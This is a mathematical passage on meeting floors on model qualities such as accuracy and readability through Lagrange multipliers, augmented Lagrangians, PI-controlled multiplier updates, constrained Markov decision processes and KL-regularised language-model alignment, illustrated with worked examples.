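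The quarter circle shows what this condition excludes. At an accuracy of 10, giving up 0.01 points of accuracy gains about 0.45 points of readability, a rate of 45 to 1. Giving up 0.0001 points gains about 0.045, a rate of almost 450 to 1. The rate grows without limit as the amount given up shrinks, which is why a floor of 10 had no matching weight there. At B the rates are limited, and the best available are 4/3 points of readability for each point of accuracy given up and 2.5 points of accuracy for each point of readability given up. The only reason no weight can reach B is that the three outcomes don't form a convex set.

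Analysts often map a front by solving the weighted sum repeatedly with different weights, a technique that *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) calls standard. The results can bunch together even where the front has no dents. Weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the quarter circle give accuracies of 0, 7.1, 8.9 and 9.5, so three of the four summaries are in the top third of the scale.

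Multipliers can still be useful on problems with dents or gaps. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that they work for any real-valued functions, smooth or not, over any set of options. His main theorem, as Brooks and Geoffrion restate it, is that the option that maximizes a weighted sum also solves the constrained problem whose limit is set at the level that option reaches. Suppose C has the highest value of r + λa. Any other behaviour at least as accurate as C has a λa at least as high, so its r can't be higher, because its total would then exceed C's. C is therefore the most readable behaviour with an accuracy of at least 10.

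The theorem doesn't let the user choose the level. As λ rises from zero, the winner's accuracy jumps from 2 to 10, and no multiplier produces a level in between. Everett acknowledged that his method might not find a solution, but called it "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one. Brooks and Geoffrion add that the required multipliers don't exist for many problems of practical interest, though some multiplier may reach a level close enough to be useful. They expect good approximations when the options lie densely near the edge of their convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them all), but the three behaviours here are too few for that.

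*A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"*, another letter in *Operations Research*, disputes Everett's description. In simple problems where only the objective is non-convex, each weighted problem is easy to solve, but the letter finds no apparent way to combine the solutions into a reasonable approximation of the one wanted. Everett's claim and this objection are compatible. C is the best summary with an accuracy of 10, but the user can't learn from this that B exists. The dual value does show that no summary with an accuracy of at least 5 has a readability above 7.75, so C is at most 3.75 points short of the best, and the actual shortfall is 2.

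Floors can reach every point on the front, even where the front is dented. To reach a given point, the floor is set equal to that point's accuracy. Any more readable behaviour that met this floor would be at least as accurate as the original point, so the original point would not have been on the front. With more than two qualities, the same argument works with a floor on all but one of them. Klamroth and Tind credit the theorem to Chankong and Haimes (1983).

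The constraints that give floors this advantage can also make the problem harder to solve. Raimundo and colleagues prefer weighted sums for mapping fronts because these sums add no constraints and so leave the problem's complexity unchanged.

The problem comes from adding the scores, not from using numbers to express importance. Klamroth and Tind describe the *weighted Chebyshev* method, which sets a target slightly above the best available score on each quality, multiplies each shortfall from the target by a number, and makes the largest result as small as possible. With a target of 10.1 on both qualities and both multipliers equal to 1, A's largest shortfall is 8.1, B's is 5.1 and C's is 6.1, so the method chooses B. It can reach any point on the front, even if the front isn't convex. Klamroth and Tind also show that its answer solves a problem with floors, in this case finding the most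 readable behaviour with an accuracy of at least 10.1 − 5.1 = 5. But the multipliers are not rates of exchange, so "one point of accuracy is worth three of readability" can't be translated directly into them.

### A multiplier at the worst point

By a standard theorem, the best point under a constraint in a smooth problem has a Lagrange multiplier under mild conditions, whether or not the front has a dent. The multiplier is a weight, so the theorem appears to contradict the claim that no weight can reach some of these points.

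Ramirez and colleagues work through a small problem that shows why it doesn't. They adapted it from two 2021 blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2

Both quantities are costs, so lower is better, and ε is a ceiling between 0 and 1. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises. The best x is therefore the largest that the ceiling allows, x* = arcsin ε. The multiplier must make the slope of cos x + λ sin x equal to zero at x*. This requires −sin x* + λ cos x* = 0, which gives

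λ* = ε/√(1 − ε²)

For ε = 0.5, x* is π/6 and λ* is about 0.577. With this multiplier as a fixed weight, the penalised objective has these values:

| x | cos x | sin x | cos x + 0.577 sin x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| π/6 (the constrained optimum) | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1.155 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.577 |

The objective is to be as low as possible, and the constrained optimum has the highest value of any x in the range. This is clear from the identity

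cos x + λ* sin x = √(1 + λ*²) cos(x − x*)

since the cosine on the right peaks at x = x*. A minimiser goes to π/2 instead, where sin x is twice the ceiling. Other weights are no better. Ramirez and colleagues prove that every weight below 1 leads to π/2 and every weight above 1 leads to 0. At exactly 1 the two ends tie.

The problem applies to summaries if readability is r = 10(1 − cos x) and accuracy is a = 10(1 − sin x). The front is then a quarter circle that bends inwards from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The ceiling of 0.5 becomes an accuracy floor of 5, and the most readable summary that meets it has a readability of only 1.34.

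The multiplier is still accurate for small changes on this front. Raising the floor from 5 to 5.1 lowers readability by about 0.057, close to the 0.058 calculated from the multiplier. But on an inward-bending front, the readability lost per point of accuracy falls as accuracy rises. Going from an accuracy of 5 to 6 loses only 0.50 points of readability, less than the 0.577 added to the weighted sum for the extra accuracy. Going from 5 down to 4 gains 0.66 points of readability, more than the 0.577 subtracted for the lost accuracy. The weighted sum rises in both directions, so the model moves away from an accuracy of 5 until it reaches one end of the front.

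The theorem guarantees only a *first-order condition*, meaning that at the right multiplier, the Lagrangian is flat at the constrained optimum. A flat point can be a peak, a dip or neither. In a convex problem, any flat point is a global optimum of the Lagrangian. In a nonconvex problem, the Lagrangian can curve the wrong way in directions that break the constraint, even at a constrained optimum, as Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*.

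A stronger condition does guarantee global optimality. A behaviour and a multiplier form a *saddle point* if the behaviour maximises L for that multiplier and the multiplier minimises L for that behaviour. Border (2019) shows in *Constrained optima and Lagrangean saddlepoints*, a set of lecture notes on convex analysis, that the behaviour in such a pair is a global solution to the constrained problem. The behaviour must meet the floor, because if it fell below, a larger multiplier would always make L smaller. If it is exactly at the floor, a − b is zero, and if it is above the floor, the multiplier that minimises L is zero. In both cases λ(a − b) is zero, so L equals the behaviour's readability. Since the highest L for that multiplier is an upper bound on the readability of any behaviour that meets the floor, no such behaviour is more readable.

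B is not part of a saddle point, because no weight selects it. The smooth example has no saddle point either. Its best bound is 0.5, from a multiplier of 1, while the lowest cost within the ceiling is 0.866, a gap of about 0.37. In a convex problem, the local price is also the multiplier that gives the best bound. Here the local price is 0.577 and the best bound comes from a multiplier of 1, and neither number works as a fixed weight.

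### Charging for the shortfall

A weight can't lead to B partly because it gives C credit for all 10 points of its accuracy, including the 5 that the user has no use for. An elastic floor removes that credit, because it charges only for the shortfall, at μ per point:

maximise r − μ max(0, b − a)

With a floor of 5, A falls short by 3 points and scores 10 − 3μ. B and C have no shortfall and score 6 and 4, so the model chooses B for any μ above 4/3. The weight on accuracy also had to exceed 4/3 for B to beat A, but it had to stay below 0.4 for B to beat C. The floor removes that upper limit because C gains nothing as μ rises. The two methods therefore affect the choice very differently, even though a developer could describe both as a penalty with a coefficient.

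Ramirez and colleagues make the same distinction. They criticise fixed penalties on the constrained quantity itself, but not classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations.

The shape of the penalty matters in smooth problems. In the example with ε = 0.5, a penalty of μ times the violation makes π/6 the global minimum if μ is above about 1.73. The multiplier of 0.577 is enough to prevent small moves past the ceiling, but not the jump to π/2, where cos x is 0.866 lower and the violation is only 0.5.

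Developers may prefer a penalty on the square of the violation because its slope doesn't change suddenly at the ceiling. But a squared penalty has almost no slope when the violation is small, so a slight violation always lowers the total. With a penalty of (k/2) times the square, the total is lowest at sin x ≈ 0.569 for k = 10 and at about 0.506 for k = 100. A larger k brings the answer closer to 0.5 but never exactly to it.

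### The augmented Lagrangian

The *augmented Lagrangian* combines a multiplier with a squared charge. The multiplier supplies the slope that the squared charge lacks at the ceiling, and the squared charge supplies the curvature that the ordinary Lagrangian lacks. Near the ceiling, the function to minimise in the example is

cos x + λ(sin x − ε) + (c/2)(sin x − ε)²

where c is the strength of the squared charge. When x is far enough inside the ceiling, the full formula replaces the last two terms with a constant, so there is no reward for going further. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien trace the function to Hestenes, Powell and Rockafellar, who published it between 1969 and 1973.

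At π/6, with the multiplier at 0.577, the ordinary Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.155, so the point is a local maximum. The squared penalty adds 0.75c to the curvature, which makes the constrained optimum a local minimum once c exceeds about 1.54. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien cite a theorem that this happens at every sufficiently regular local solution of a constrained problem if c is large enough.

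The dip at π/6 is not always the lowest point. At c = 4 the function is 0.866 at π/6 but 0.79 at π/2, so a search over the whole range would choose π/2. At c = 6 the value at π/2 rises to 1.04, and π/6 becomes the global minimum. Even then, a search that moves downhill in small steps could get stuck at π/2 if it started nearby, because sin x is nearly flat there and the penalty hardly changes with each step.

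For the three behaviours, an augmented Lagrangian with c = 1 and a multiplier of zero subtracts half the squared shortfall from readability. A scores 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, B scores 6 and C scores 4. The model chooses B, and the bound falls from 7.75 to 6, so the duality gap is zero.

### Damped multiplier updates

Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain version of the adaptive multiplier, *gradient descent–ascent*, fails to find these points in the cosine example. The multiplier rises while the constraint is violated and falls while there is slack, but depending on ε, x either oscillates around the solution or stops at an end of the range.

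For any fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian in this example has a maximum but no minimum between the ends, so each downhill step moves x away from the solution. The multiplier corrects this only after violations have accumulated. If x reaches 0, the ceiling is slack, so the multiplier falls to zero, and x stays there because the slope of cos x is also zero. If x reaches π/2, the multiplier grows but has no effect however large it becomes, because it multiplies the slope of sin x, which is zero there.

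Proportional–integral (PI) control fixes this by making the multiplier respond to the latest change in the violation as well. If g is the violation, sin x − ε, the update that Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien study is

new λ = λ + η × (current g) + ω × (current g − previous g)

with any negative result replaced by zero. The number η is the dual step size and ω sets the amount of damping. Over many updates, the changes in g add up to the current g minus the first one. Apart from the starting values, and as long as λ stays above zero, the multiplier is therefore a running total of η × g plus ω times the current violation. The squared charge in the augmented Lagrangian has the same effect on each step, since its slope also adds c times the current violation to the weight.

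Suppose ε is 0.5, ω is 4 and the running total has reached 0.577. At x = 0.6 the violation is about 0.065, so the weight rises to 0.84 and the next step moves x back towards the solution, π/6. With the weight fixed at 0.577, the step would move x further away. At x = 0.45 there is slack of about 0.065, so the weight falls to 0.32 and x moves back towards the solution.

Ramirez and colleagues tested damped updates on the example with x starting at 0.5 and the multiplier at zero. After 1,000 iterations, x had reached the constrained optimum at every ceiling they tried, including 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the multiplier had reached ε/√(1 − ε²). A fixed weight can't produce any of these solutions. Their damping was equivalent to ω = 12, well above the minimum given by the curvature calculation, which is about 1.0 for a ceiling of 0.1, 1.5 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.8. The test shows that the mechanism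 works, but with only one variable and one starting point, it is weak evidence of how easily a developer could find a suitable ω for a large network.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, for constraints that must hold exactly, such as "accuracy equal to 5", PI control and the augmented Lagrangian take the model through identical steps if ω = c and the starting multipliers correspond. For floors and ceilings, which are inequalities, the steps can differ because the two methods replace negative multipliers with zero at different places in the calculation. The methods still settle at the same solutions, given a regularity condition. With enough damping and small enough steps, PI control can settle at any sufficiently regular local solution of the constrained problem, and only at such solutions.

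These guarantees are local. The method converges if it starts close enough to a solution, but that solution may be worse than another elsewhere on the front. A model trained this way could meet an accuracy floor of 5 and still be less readable than it could be with that floor.

The equivalence also depends on taking only one gradient step on the model per multiplier update. With several steps per update, the multiplier stays fixed after the first, and the remaining steps minimise the ordinary Lagrangian, which may not have a minimum at the solution. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly in that case.

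More damping makes more solutions reachable and reduces oscillation, but too much makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence. The right amount depends on the curvature at the solution, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest adapting ω during training with the schedules that engineers already use for c, such as increasing ω when violations aren't shrinking fast enough.

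## Meeting an average floor by mixing behaviours

So far the model has had to pick one behaviour and use it every time, but it can also choose at random. Suppose it writes a summary of type A with probability 5/8 and one of type C with probability 3/8. Its average accuracy is

(5/8) × 2 + (3/8) × 10 = 5

and its average readability is

(5/8) × 10 + (3/8) × 4 = 7.75

This mixture meets a floor of 5 on average accuracy and is 1.75 points more readable than B. Its readability equals the dual value, so the duality gap is zero. The user with the medical summaries may still not want it, because five in eight summaries have an accuracy of only 2.

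The averages of such mixtures fill the straight line between A and C, so the front no longer has a dent. For any average floor b between 2 and 10, the best mixture gives C a share of (b − 2)/8 and has a readability of 10 − 0.75(b − 2). Each extra point of required accuracy lowers readability by 0.75, so the same weight of 0.75 matches all of these floors.

At the matching weight, λ = 0.75, though, A, C and every mixture of the two tie, as happens on any straight stretch of the front. The right proportion therefore has to be worked out from the floor.

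An adaptive multiplier has the same trouble. Take a floor of 5 and η = 0.1, start at λ = 0, and let the model use the best behaviour for the current weight in every round. A is 3 points short of the floor, so each round of A raises the weight by 0.3. C is 5 points above it, so each round of C lowers the weight by 0.5. From the second round onwards, the weight repeats a cycle of eight rounds:

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
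|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (λ) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Choice | A | A | C | A | A | C | A | C |

The cycle contains five rounds of A and three of C, the same proportions as the best mixture, but no single round has an accuracy of 5. A developer who released the version from a random round would have a five in eight chance of releasing A, which falls below the floor. Averaging the weights doesn't help, because their average over the cycle is 0.65, which selects A. With a smaller η, the weight stays closer to 0.75, but the model still switches between A and C.

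### Floors on a sequence of decisions

The general form of this problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step an agent is in some state, takes an action, collects several rewards and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the move depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the problem is to

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

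where Vᵢ(π) is the expected total of the i-th reward and cᵢ is its floor. Often a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The choice between A, B and C is the simplest case, with one state, three actions and one step.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the discounted problem has no gap if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy exceeds every floor. The result isn't obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. Their proof describes each policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action. A reward's expected total is proportional to the average of its values weighted by these shares. For any blend of two policies' shares, some third policy has exactly the blended shares. Its expected totals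 lie on the straight line between those of the first two, as with the mixtures of A and C, so the front has no dents.

The proof assumes that the agent can use any probabilities, while a neural network can only approximate them. Paternain and colleagues show that with such a network, the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most an amount proportional to the approximation error. They concede that many networks in use approximate distributions poorly, because they output only a mean and sometimes a variance. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap grew as they made the policy coarser, and with the coarsest policies the agent couldn't learn the task.

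They concluded that floors and weights trace the same front. But two years later, the same four researchers showed that a user who knows the right weight may still be unable to find the right policy.

### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to watch two regions, R1 and R2, with a third state, R0, between them. From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2 it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. These shares are undiscounted long-run averages.

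The two floors take up two thirds of the time, so the agent can spend at most a third in R0. One policy that reaches this maximum chooses each allowed action with probability 1/2. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of time spent in R0, R1 and R2. The agent leaves R1 at rate x₁/2 and enters it from R0 at rate x₀/2. These rates must be equal in the long run, so x₁ = x₀. Likewise, x₂ = x₀, so all three shares are 1/3.

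If we replace the floors with weights, a step in R0 earns 1, a step in R1 earns λ₁ and a step in R2 earns λ₂. The Lagrangian also subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect the choice. The table leaves out the cases that only swap R1 and R2.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Time in R0 | Time in R1 | Time in R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, λ₁ higher | Alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
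| Both below 1 and equal | Return to R0 every other step | 1/2 | R1 and R2 share the other 1/2 | |
| λ₁ = 1, λ₂ below 1 | Anything that avoids R2 | up to 1/2 | the rest | 0 |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Go to R1 and stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both above 1 and equal | Stay in R1 or R2, whichever comes first | 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | any | any | any |

In the second row, the agent spends only half its time in R1 and R2 combined, but the floors require two thirds, so it misses at least one. It also misses at least one in the first, third and fourth rows, and in the fifth, where each run spends all its time in a single region. Both floors can hold only in the last row, where every step earns 1 in any region, so every policy is optimal. These policies include the one with probabilities of 1/2, but also staying in R1 forever, which misses the floor for R2.

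These weights are the right multipliers. With both at 1, the Lagrangian is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for every policy, which equals the most time the agent can spend in R0 under the floors, so there is no duality gap. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the right multipliers always make the best policy optimal for the weighted sum. Those multipliers may also make many other policies optimal, some of which may break the floors.

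Such ties are to be expected in general. The best policy under floors often has to be random, but a weighted sum turns the constrained problem into an ordinary decision process, with one reward and no floors, and such a process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Any weight that makes a random policy optimal therefore makes a deterministic one optimal too.

The zero gap in this example came from a direct check, because the 2019 proof covers only discounted totals. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) has since proved a general result for long-run averages with one floor. The result requires that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The monitoring problem violates the stronger assumptions of earlier proofs, because an agent that never leaves R1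 or R2 stays in whichever it reaches first.

The proof was difficult because a few mixtures can be impossible to achieve exactly. For example, an agent that starts in R1 and follows a fixed policy can't spend exactly half its time in R1 and half in R2, because it has to cross R0 between them. It can get as close as it likes by leaving each region rarely enough. The proof shows that only such borderline cases are missing and that their absence doesn't create a gap. The question remains open for processes in which the agent can get trapped in separate parts of the state space.

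A gap can also return when the policy must allow for uncertain transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a positive gap that disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

### Updating the multiplier during use

The agent in the monitoring problem doesn't need randomness if it can keep track of what it has done. Repeating the timetable R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2 forever gives each state a third of the time. A policy that depends only on the current state can't follow this timetable, because the agent must sometimes stay in R1 and sometimes leave.

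Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the missing memory by treating the multipliers as part of the state, a method they call *state augmentation*. During training, the agent learns what to do in each state for every combination of multipliers. During use, it adjusts each region's multiplier after every fixed-length period by the usual adaptive rule, which here compares the region's floor with the share of the last period spent there. As long as no multiplier has been cut off at zero, each one is proportional to how far the agent's total time in that region falls short of the floor. Once λ₁ is above both 1 and λ₂, the agent goes to R1 and stays there until λ₁ has fallen far enough.

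The theorem requires bounded rewards, at least one policy that exceeds every floor, and periods that give unbiased estimates of the long-run averages. Under these conditions, the agent meets every floor in the long run with probability one. Its expected average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where η is the dual step size and B is a bound on how far any single reward can be from its floor. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions but not any particular period.

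In a simulation of the three-state problem, the agent's policy in R1 switched between always leaving and always staying. The share of time in R1 did not equal one third in any single period, but its average over all periods did. In another experiment, an agent learned to patrol four regions of a square, with floors of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. It met all four floors in each of 100 test runs of 200,000 steps each.

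Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, store the accumulated shortfall instead of a multiplier. The penalty for further shortfall is zero while the agent is ahead of its floor, then rises in proportion to the accumulated shortfall, up to a cap. This keeps the reward in any given situation fixed, whereas each change to a multiplier changes the reward the agent is trying to learn about. Yu, Bae and Lee prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall after T steps is at most of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and the loss of reward has a bound of the same order. The bound on the average shortfall therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so a run 100 times as long reduces it about tenfold.

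The three behaviours can work the same way. If the provider keeps updating the weight while users request summaries, the model keeps repeating the cycle of five A's and three C's, and average accuracy is 5. But the provider then has to measure accuracy in use and maintain a model that responds correctly to any weight.

### Averaging the policies

The alternative is to save the policies from every round of training and choose among them at random. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which trains language models under a limit on a cost, takes this approach, and its theoretical guarantee applies to a uniform mixture of all the policies from the run.

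In the A and C cycle, drawing afresh for every request gives the best mixture. If the provider draws once and releases the result to everyone, it may well release A. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this objection to mixtures in general, since the floor holds only in expectation over the draw and any single policy may violate it badly. They also object to the memory needed to store every policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging a network's parameters instead does not produce the average of the policies.

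The draw must also select a whole policy, which the agent then follows for a while. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe drawing actions from the average policy, but averaging the action probabilities separately in each state can violate the floors. Suppose the agent in the monitoring problem spends a third of its periods alternating between R0 and R1, a third alternating between R0 and R2, a sixth staying in R1 and a sixth staying in R2. If the periods are long, each state gets a third of the time. But the policy that stays in R1 is used in only a sixth of the periods, so an agent that uses the averaged probabilities leaves R1 five times in six. It spends about 45% of its time in R0 and only 27% in each of the other two regions. Drawing a whole policy and averaging the probabilities are equivalent when the model gives one complete response to one prompt, as with the summaries.

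### Stopping at a single policy

Most developers want to stop training and release the last policy. Solving the weighted problem completely in every round, as in the A and C example, makes the jumps easy to see, but smaller training steps don't remove them. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues alternated small updates of the policy and the multipliers on the monitoring problem, the policy still switched back and forth. It also switched late, about 8,000 rollouts (short runs of ten steps) after λ₁ passed 1, because the agent had to relearn what to do. Meanwhile the multiplier kept growing, which made the temporary violations larger.

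*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates the instability with problems of a very simple kind. In the one-dimensional case, one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take steps of size α at the same time, then

new x = x + αy and new y = y − αx

and the squared distance from the solution, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + α² with every step. The pair spirals outwards, so a later stopping point is no safer than an earlier one.

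Researchers have since found ways to make the last policy reliable. One is *entropy regularisation*, which adds a small reward for randomness to the objective, so that each set of weights has a single best policy. In the monitoring problem with both weights at 1, all policies earn the same before this reward is added, so the most random policy becomes the best. It chooses each allowed action with probability 1/2 and meets both floors exactly. The weights can stay at 1 because the example is symmetrical. With unequal floors, they would have to move slightly away from 1.

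Several groups have used such regularisation since 2022, often under demanding assumptions, such as that the process can start in any state. Lu and colleagues drop that assumption and allow several floors. Their simplest method starts from a carefully chosen policy and updates the policy and the multipliers once each per round. It ends with a single policy whose reward and constraint errors are both of order ε. The number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. The proofs cover tables of states and actions and a simple class of policies built from fixed features, but not large neural networks.

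The other remedy is the optimistic method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. In each round, the method predicts the next policy and multipliers, then uses that prediction to make the actual updates, which dampens the spiral. In a language model, the usual KL penalty for moving away from a reference model already removes the ties. If training can choose response probabilities freely, the last policy converges to the best one that meets the floors. For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on the estimation error and on how well the network can represent the best policy.

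## When a weight is enough for a language model

The training that makes language models follow human preferences usually includes a KL penalty, the same charge that removed the ties between policies in the monitoring problem. With a floor on average accuracy, the problem is to

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[a] ≥ b

Here E[r] and E[a] are the average readability and accuracy of the policy's responses, π_ref is the *reference model* (the model before this stage of training), and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the sum over all responses y of π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. Developers include the penalty because r is a learned estimate of what people want, and a model trained only to maximize that estimate often gets worse at what people actually want.

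In this problem, every floor on an average score that the model can exceed has a matching weight, and exactly one policy is best under that weight. Both claims require that the model can assign any probabilities to its responses.

### Why there is no gap

As with A and C, mixing two policies half and half gives average scores exactly halfway between theirs. The mixture's KL divergence is at most the average of theirs, and strictly less if the policies differ. For example, if the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, a policy that always writes A and one that always writes C each have a divergence of ln 3, about 1.10, but their half-and-half mixture has a divergence of only 0.41. Mixing therefore never lowers the objective below the average of the two policies' values, which makes the objective concave. Because the objective is concave and the floor is linear in the probabilities,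 the problem is convex.

The front therefore has no dents when penalised readability, E[r] − β KL, replaces readability, and a straight line touches it at the best policy that meets the floor. If some policy exceeds the floor, the line can't be vertical, so its slope gives a finite weight. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) states the result for any number of floors. If one policy exceeds all of them, the duality gap is zero, and the best policy and its multipliers form a saddle point.

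A floor of 10 in the example fails this condition, because only a policy that always writes C meets that floor. The gap is still zero, but the bound approaches the true value only as λ goes to infinity, so no finite weight is enough. The usual exception for linear floors doesn't apply, because it requires a policy that meets the floor while giving every response some probability.

### The policy as a formula

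For a fixed weight λ, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[r + λ(a − b)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Define a policy π_λ by

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r + λ(a − b))/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r + λ(a − b) = β ln(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this into the Lagrangian leaves

L(π, λ) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The last term is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ is the one best policy for this weight, and the value it attains is the dual function, D(λ) = β ln Z. The factor exp(−λb/β) is the same for every response and cancels, so the policy can also be written as

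π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((r + λa)/β)

The model starts from the reference probabilities and shifts them towards responses with a high weighted sum. With many prompts, each has its own Z but the same weight λ, and D(λ) is the average of β ln Z over the prompts.

The slope of D at λ is the policy's average accuracy minus the floor. The curvature of D is the variance of accuracy among the responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. The curvature is never negative, so D has no false minimum where a search could get stuck. At D's minimum, average accuracy equals the floor, unless the floor is slack and λ is zero.

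### The three behaviours with a KL penalty

Let the reference model write A, B and C equally often, and let β be 2 and the floor 5. The formula gives these results:

| Weight (λ) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean readability | Mean accuracy | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 9.29 | 2.68 | 8.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.670 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 8.35 | 3.82 | 7.40 |
| 0.622 | 0.514 | 0.177 | 0.309 | 7.44 | 5.00 | 7.27 |
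| 0.75 | 0.414 | 0.172 | 0.414 | 6.83 | 5.83 | 7.32 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.629 | 5.67 | 7.45 | 7.73 |

The weight that matches the floor is 0.622, where D is lowest. The policy's mean readability is 7.44 and its KL penalty is 0.17, so the objective is about 7.27, the same as the dual value.

Accuracy now rises smoothly with the weight instead of jumping from 2 to 10 as λ passes 0.75. The adaptive rule that cycled forever without the penalty now converges. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.23, 0.41 and 0.53 in the first three rounds and then approaches 0.622.

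B is the best answer when every summary must have an accuracy of 5, but only 18% of the summaries are type B. About half are still type A, so the weight matches only a minimum on average accuracy.

How precisely the developer needs to know the weight depends on β. When average accuracy is exactly 5, the share of C must be 0.6 times the share of A. By the formula, this ratio is exp((8λ − 6)/β), so

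λ = 0.75 + (β/8) ln 0.6 ≈ 0.75 − 0.064β

As β shrinks, the weight approaches 0.75, and the policy approaches the mixture of five A's to three C's that is best without a penalty. The policy also becomes very sensitive to the weight. At β = 2, raising the weight by 0.01 adds about 0.06 to average accuracy. At β = 0.1, the same change raises it from 5 to about 6.6.

For this reason the zero gap doesn't justify choosing a weight just because it seems plausible. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) has the same no-gap result and still warns against fixing λ in advance, which it calls the "scalarization fallacy". A weight of 0.5 in the example gives an average accuracy of 4.3. The developer has to find the right weight, and can use the dual function to do so with little computation.

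### Finding the weight before training

An adaptive multiplier requires another round of training each time the weight changes. Huang and colleagues noticed that this is unnecessary when the dual function D has a closed form, because D then depends only on the reference model and the scores. They call their two-stage approach *dualization*.

The developer collects responses from the reference model and scores each one for both qualities. To estimate what a policy with weight λ would do, the developer gives each response a share proportional to exp((r + λa)/β) among the samples for the same prompt. This estimates average accuracy for any λ without any training, and ordinary gradient descent then finds the λ that minimizes D. Each floor adds only one unknown, and the same scored responses can be reused for other floors and other values of β.

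In the second stage, the developer trains the model once, with r + λa as the reward. Huang and colleagues do this with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement-learning step. They choose the winner of each pair at random, and a response is more likely to win the further its weighted sum exceeds the other's.

A second version replaces the score models with two language models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other only for safety. By the formula for the best policy, β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the score that model π was trained on, apart from a constant for each prompt. The developer can therefore calculate both scores from the models' response probabilities.

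With several floors, the multipliers are unique unless some combination of the scores depends only on the prompt. For example, if a developer imposed the same floor through two accuracy scorers that always agreed, only the sum of their weights would matter.

### A floor relative to the reference model

Huang and colleagues don't require an absolute level. Their floor is a margin over the reference model:

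average score of the trained model − average score of the reference model ≥ b

On a fixed set of prompts, a floor and a margin are interchangeable. The reference model in the example has an average accuracy of 5.67, so a floor of 5 is the same as a margin of −0.67.

A margin has an advantage over an absolute floor when the scores come from comparisons between responses. Comparisons show how much better one response to a prompt is than another, but adding 3 points to the score of every response to that prompt would fit them equally well. Whether a response meets a floor of 5 therefore depends on an arbitrary constant, which cancels out of a margin because a margin is the difference between two scores.

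The drawback for the user with the medical summaries is that a margin doesn't measure how accurate they are. "One point better than the old model" is of little use if the old model was bad. Comparisons alone can't give her a meaningful floor of 5. For that, she needs a scorer whose 5 always stands for the same thing, such as agreement with a doctor's checklist.

### How well the predicted weights worked

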